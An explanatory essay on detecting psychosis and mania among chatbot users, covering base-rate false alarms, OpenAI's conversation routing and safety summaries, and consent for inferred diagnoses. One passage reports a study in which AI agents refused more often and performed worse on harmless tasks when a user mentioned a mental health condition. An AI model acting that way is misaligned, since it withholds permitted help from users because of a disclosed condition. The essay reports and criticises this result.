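Suppose a detector for psychosis and mania is right 99% of the time, both for users who are in these states and for those who are not. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07% of weekly users, it would give these results in a group of one million:

| | In one of these states | Not in one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 693 | 9,993 | 10,686 |

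Only 693 of the 10,686 flagged users, about 6.5%, are true cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of individual messages are true cases, so about 1% of flagged messages would be.

About 6.5% of flagged users are true cases, and finding the seven missed cases would hardly change that share. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 41%. Adding a second detector, equally accurate and with independent errors, would raise it to 87% among users flagged by both. But two detectors run on the same conversation are unlikely to have independent errors, since a novelist writing a manic character could trigger both.

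A classifier that does well on a balanced test set can be wrong about most of what it flags when cases are rare. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise delusion-related language in Reddit posts. On a test set in which about half the posts contained such language, it found 88% of them, and 94% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged nearly 6% of the posts without such language. At a prevalence of 0.07%, about 1% of its flags would be correct.

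### Sending conversations to another model

A developer can use a detector to decide which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. Routing also lets a developer train one model heavily on difficult conversations without making the everyday model more cautious.

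Tests began that month. Willison (2025) quotes a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the system switched models one message at a time, and only temporarily. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but the technology news site The Decoder reported that users received no notice of a switch. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes some subscribers' objections to "silent overrides".

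OpenAI's router covered "sensitive and emotional topics". Far more people raise such topics than are psychotic or manic, so more of the router's flags would correctly identify what it was looking for than if it had looked only for psychosis or mania. But most of the people it rerouted were probably in no danger.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after someone is flagged. If, as before, a careful reply spares each person in one of these states 100 points of harm, the total for the 693 true cases is 69,300 points. The table subtracts the harm to the 9,993 people flagged by mistake, using invented values for that harm.

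| What follows a flag | Cost to each well user | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The help requested, plus one question about sleep | 0.1 points | about 68,300 |
| A cautious reply in place of encouragement | 1 point | about 59,300 |
| A locked account or a call to a relative | 20 points | about −130,600 |

The first row overestimates the benefit, because one question will not prevent as much harm as a stronger reply. But if it prevented only a tenth as much, the benefit would still be about 5,900 points. A drastic response needs a much more reliable detector, or a person who checks the case first.

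Some evidence suggests that mild changes have little downside for ordinary users. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported tests of safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. In difficult multi-conversation tests about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 39%. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, though a few may have felt insulted without affecting the average. The summaries also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they would not yet help a manic user who has stopped sleeping.

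Shimgekar and colleagues tried an even lighter change that required no retraining. They simulated users from the posts of people who often wrote about experiences such as paranoia, and had them talk to three models for 34 turns. Delusion-related language increased over the conversation, but it decreased when they gave the model a classifier's score, between 0 and 1, for the user's latest message. A score lets a model become slightly more careful without first deciding that someone is ill. However, the researchers do not report using the score with their comparison group of ordinary users, so the effect of false alarms is unknown. The same classifier also supplied the score and measured most of the improvement, and that improvement may partly reflect a change of subject.

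### Consent and guessed diagnoses

A flag can also worsen the service a user gets. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave AI agents tasks to carry out with software tools and varied what the agents knew about the user. On harmless tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 62.3% with no information about the user and 55.7% with a short, ordinary biography. Adding the sentence "I have a mental health condition" lowered the score to 51.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.5%, 50.7% and 44.6% under the same three conditions. Refusals of these tasks also increased.

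The added sentence had a modest effect, which was often not statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests. The tasks also weren't conversations about distress. Still, the result is a reason not to let a suspected diagnosis influence everything a chatbot does. A user who mentions a condition can at least guess why the service has changed, but someone wrongly flagged by a detector may never find out. More than nine in ten of the people flagged by the detector described above would be flagged wrongly.

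Shimgekar and colleagues argue that scores like theirs may count as health-related data, even though they are not diagnoses. They call for consent, a clear explanation of what the system infers, and fixed rules for when it should escalate a case. They also warn that someone could use such scores to target advertising at vulnerable people. OpenAI says it keeps its safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not for general personalisation. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes. OpenAI's announcement does not mention any way for users to read or correct them.

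Consent is especially awkward in psychosis. Telling someone who fears surveillance that software is assessing their messages could deepen the fear, but assessing them secretly would partly justify it. People who have been ill before could agree to monitoring while they are well, as with an advance directive. Asking every user at sign-up would include people who later have a first episode, but few would consider that possibility when answering.

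Developers can avoid part of the problem by having the chatbot respond to what the user has said. For example, it can say "You mentioned sleeping three hours a night," which the user can confirm or correct, without storing a guess about their mental health.
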